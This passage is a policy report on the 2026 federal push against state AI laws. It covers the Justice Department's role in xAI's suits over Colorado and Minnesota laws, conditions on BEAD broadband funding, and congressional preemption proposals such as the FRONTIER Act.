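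The department may have had a procedural reason for choosing equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the Attorney General to join certain private suits about race or sex discrimination if they are important to the general public. The announcement first quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Civil Rights Division, and does not mention the Task Force, so it is hard to know how much of the work the Task Force did. Still, the case matched the order closely. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had used almost the same words.

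After the federal government joined the case, xAI agreed not to ask for a preliminary injunction until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had finished writing rules under the law, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided that request. The law was not due to take effect until June, so the agreement did not interrupt any enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* warned other companies to keep watching the case, since they still had to work out whether and how to comply.

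The legislature then repealed and replaced the law, and there is no sign that the court ruled on the equal protection claims first. The repeal had happened by 13 July, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the FTC's proposal, which still singled out the old version.

Colorado officials were already reconsidering the law before Trump signed the order, so this is not clearly a victory for the order. Governor Polis had backed the federal moratorium, and the legislature had postponed the law. The lawsuit may have given legislators another reason to abandon the law, but there is no way to tell whether they would have kept it otherwise.

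### Minnesota

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, bans "nudification", the use of AI to turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude image. It applies to website operators and software developers who let users do this, with penalties of up to $500,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the state Senate passed it unanimously and only one House member did not support it. Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026, five months after the order.

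xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban was overbroad and restricted speech because of its content. It also complained that a company could be liable without knowing about or intending the image, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. xAI said its own policies already forbade users to make such pictures. Under a strict rule of this kind, a company that tries to block them can still face a penalty when a user gets around its safeguards.

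The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party, a smaller commitment than its intervention in Colorado. Constantin reports that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the Minnesota law. It argued that the state's ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

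Neither point is enough to defeat a state law. A state may usually go further than Congress unless Congress has set a ceiling. The effect on the industry is a matter for Congress, though a court might give it some weight in a Dormant Commerce Clause case. xAI's suit relied on the First Amendment.

The department got involved in the case even though Minnesota defends its ban partly as a way to fight child sexual abuse material. The order's exception for child safety covers only the recommendation to Congress.

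Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

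xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the appeal continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought that the First Amendment claim was strong, but nobody outside the court can tell, or say whether the department's filing made any difference. The pause may also be narrower than the headlines suggested, because xAI had asked the district court to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI, not against every company.

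### The record by October 2026

NCSL and its partners were right to expect litigation, and Colorado and Minnesota both had to spend time and money defending their laws. It is less clear that the order caused the lawsuits. xAI had its own reasons to sue, and its claim in Minnesota would have been the same without the order. The threat of federal lawsuits also did not stop legislatures from acting. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were regulating AI more.

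By early October 2026, the Justice Department had apparently not filed its own lawsuit against any state AI law. It had moved to join a private suit in Colorado and filed a statement in another in Minnesota. Of the two laws, a court had blocked only Minnesota's, pending xAI's appeal.

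## Conditions on federal grants and bills in Congress

A threat to a state's grant can sway its legislature before anyone goes to court, while a lawsuit removes a state AI law only if a judge agrees. NASCIO and NCSL made this point in their joint statement when they complained about "uncertainty around federal funding." The uncertainty lasted well into 2026, though not in the form the order had suggested. The Commerce Department held up broadband money for all states, whatever their AI laws, and apparently took none away from any state because of an AI law.

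### The broadband money at stake

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it about $42 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among the states, which pay internet companies to connect places without good service. In 2025 NTIA restructured the program to favor the cheapest ways of connecting people, which helps explain why so much money is left. These non-deployment funds come to about $20 billion, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), so the order made nearly half of the program's money uncertain.

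The Supreme Court set out the main limits on grant conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had decided to withhold 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and South Dakota sued and lost. The Court said that a condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are agreeing to, must relate to the purpose of the spending, and must not be so heavy that it compels states to accept. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress had failed the last test by threatening to take all Medicaid money, more than 10% of an average state's budget, from states that refused to expand the program.

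Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. The AI condition's biggest legal weakness is that it came from the president. In 2018 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities for limiting their cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized him to. Representative Matsui made the same argument about BEAD at a House hearing on 30 June 2026, saying that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

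NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". That argument might help the government show that the condition relates to the program's purpose, since many AI services need fast connections. It would help less with a law like Colorado's original one, because a rule on hiring software has little to do with whether rural homes get fiber. NTIA also has some power to decide what states may buy with leftover money, but that is different from excluding a state because of a law it has passed.

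Timing is another problem for the government. Roll Call reported that NTIA had approved the final construction plans of every state except California and Illinois by June. States had joined the program under a law with no AI condition, and the Supreme Court has said the federal government may not surprise states with new conditions after they accept the money.

States would have a harder time proving coercion. Together they spend roughly $3 trillion a year, so a one-time payment of $20 billion is under 1% of a single year's spending. That share is much closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to Medicaid.

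The order's separate instruction on discretionary grants, for which agencies choose the recipients, raises the same question of authority for each program. Grant laws vary widely in how much discretion they give agencies over terms, so an agency could have a reasonable case for attaching a condition about state AI laws to a grant for AI research but a poor one for attaching it to a grant for school meals equipment. It is unclear whether any agency has imposed such a condition.

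### What the Commerce Department did

The Commerce Department missed the order's March deadline for a notice on the broadband condition and also delayed its general guidance on how states could use the leftover money. Roth told the House in June that the guidance would come "this summer" and that there was "no final decision" on the notice.

On 3 September the administration let states spend some of the money on another round of construction, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026). NTIA put off its decision on other uses, as reported the next day in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026). It is unclear whether a state's AI laws count against it under the September policy. States were still waiting at the end of the month, when six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed the department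 for an answer, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

NCSL's complaint about uncertainty is therefore valid, but the order was probably not the only cause. Roth said NTIA was being careful because it wanted the spending to produce measurable results and not duplicate other programs. Those reasons for a slow rule would have applied without any dispute over AI, and states with no AI laws could not plan around the money either.

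The delay also made the AI condition hard to challenge. A state that had lost its money could have asked a court to restore it, but a judge may decide that a state that only fears losing money has not yet suffered any harm.

The administration used BEAD to pressure states over other kinds of regulation. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported on 3 November that California had taken the money but still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on carriers of last resort, which are phone companies that must serve anyone in their area. Although the dispute is not about AI, it gives legislators some reason to take conditions on broadband funding seriously.

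### Bills that legislators held back

Virginia is the best evidence that the threat to broadband funding worked without any loss of money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that the threat had influenced lawmakers there to hold back on AI legislation. The summary does not name the bills or give their number, and legislators drop bills for many reasons. Still, the finding matches Travis Hall's prediction that the order would "chill" state oversight.

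The pressure was more direct in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286. The bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

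A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass. Accounts of the letter mention no threat to Utah's funding, so this was a Republican White House putting political pressure on a Republican legislature. Any president could have done that without an executive order.

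Defying the White House on AI did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in the next session. Many factors affect a primary result, but other Republican legislators may conclude that they can also defy the White House on AI and survive politically.

### The White House framework

Section 8 of the order called for a legislative recommendation, which came out on 20 March 2026. Under it, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate the development of AI, unduly burden its lawful use, or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, control over zoning, and rules for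 their own use of AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be overridden because they regulate developers. Minnesota's nudification ban would also be at risk, since a company can be liable for pictures its users make. Laws that require state agencies to list their AI systems would remain in force.

The exception for general laws offers limited protection because legislatures wrote the disputed laws specifically for AI. The framework may protect fewer of these laws than the order did. Section 8(b) of the order directed officials not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety, while the framework exempts "generally applicable" child protection laws, including those on AI-generated abuse material. On a strict reading, a law written only for chatbots that talk to minors would not qualify.

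NCSL called the framework "mixed news for states' rights". This fits the list of exceptions, but the framework was mostly bad news for states on the laws that mattered most in the dispute. It would rely on existing regulators and industry standards instead of a new federal AI agency, so Congress could remove California's reporting duty without creating a federal equivalent. In December, NCSL had warned of this kind of gap.

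Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the first full legislative text for a federal AI framework, covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. According to her outline, the bill would preempt state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks, and most state laws on digital replicas of people. That could include much of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place. MultiState thought it faced significant political hurdles, and there is no sign that it had advanced by December.

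### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would create federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent checks for advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

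The draft was therefore less drastic than the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal rules to replace state laws. Trahan's office said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would still have displaced a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The draft was meant to leave state laws on how people use AI in place, since the freeze applied to development.

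On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected that this distinction would not work, predicting in a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. If a state banned hiring software that discriminates, the company that made the software could argue that it can comply only by retraining its model, and that the state's rule therefore regulates development. A judge might reject the argument, but the state would still have to spend money answering it.

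The signers made up fewer than 3% of state legislators and wrote as individuals, as in ARI's earlier letters. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and that an AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The larger developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the law. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

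Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws Section 9 targets. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, enforce their general laws, and set rules for their own purchases.

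Under that text, Fiefia's HB 286 would have lost its safety plan and its 15-day reporting rule. The child protection plan would have survived. The whistleblowers' right to sue probably would have too, because it is outside the three areas.

If "new" means adopted after the federal law, California's SB 53 would survive, because it was already in force when Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill. The sponsors did not intend that result. A court might follow their summary, but it would give more weight to the statute's text. The summary also includes no time limit, so within its three areas the July bill could have restricted states more than the three-year freeze.

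It also set a federal ceiling, which NCSL's directive opposes. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that switched to "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is close to what NCSL has asked for since 2025.

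Deciding which law is more protective will sometimes be hard. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows 15 days and also covers near misses. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear who would make the comparison, or whether they would judge each duty separately or the law as a whole.

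### Where the bills stood in December

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, said at a Washington event on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". According to Keith, he gave the example of state laws that require companies to check users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. Two strict laws can conflict, and a federal minimum leaves both in place.

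CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the savings would disappear if state laws had little effect on how fast businesses adopt AI, and the size of that effect is disputed.

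At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies a nearly uniform standard, but at the strictest level, which the industry is unlikely to accept.

Fiefia, the third panelist, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own bill covered parts of both areas. He defended state action by arguing that Congress had not acted, and he objected to a three-year preemption clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes that clause to the "Frontier AI Act", but it comes from the June draft.

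No bill preempting state AI laws had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by the start of January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

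The annual defense bill was the other possible route, as it had been in 2025. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. It is unclear whether either version contained language on state AI laws.

### State laws and the governors' principles

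States continued to legislate in the meantime. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, starting in 2028. Minnesota passed its nudification ban. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its law with a milder one. MultiState observed that lawmakers in both parties were still introducing more AI bills despite federal opposition.

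In September, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia also issued executive orders or took other steps toward AI standards, according to *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026). Virginia's governor acted even though the state's legislators had reportedly held back earlier in the year.

Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, chairs the National Governors Association. He led a group with Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, and Democrat Josh Stein of North Carolina. The group published its principles on 22 November in *Governors Call for AI Action* (National Governors Association, 2026). They wanted the federal government to handle national and international risks from AI development, and the states to protect residents and govern how people use AI. They also called for independent safety reviews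 of advanced models and for rules that do not favor large companies over small ones. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

NCSL agrees with much of this. In its directive, it also asks for federal evaluations of the most advanced models and for coordination between the federal and state governments. But the governors divide regulation between those governments by subject, while NCSL wants states to be free to exceed federal standards on any subject. If Congress followed the governors' division strictly, it could take over the regulation of developers and preempt California's SB 53. Under its directive, NCSL would oppose that result even if the federal replacement were good.
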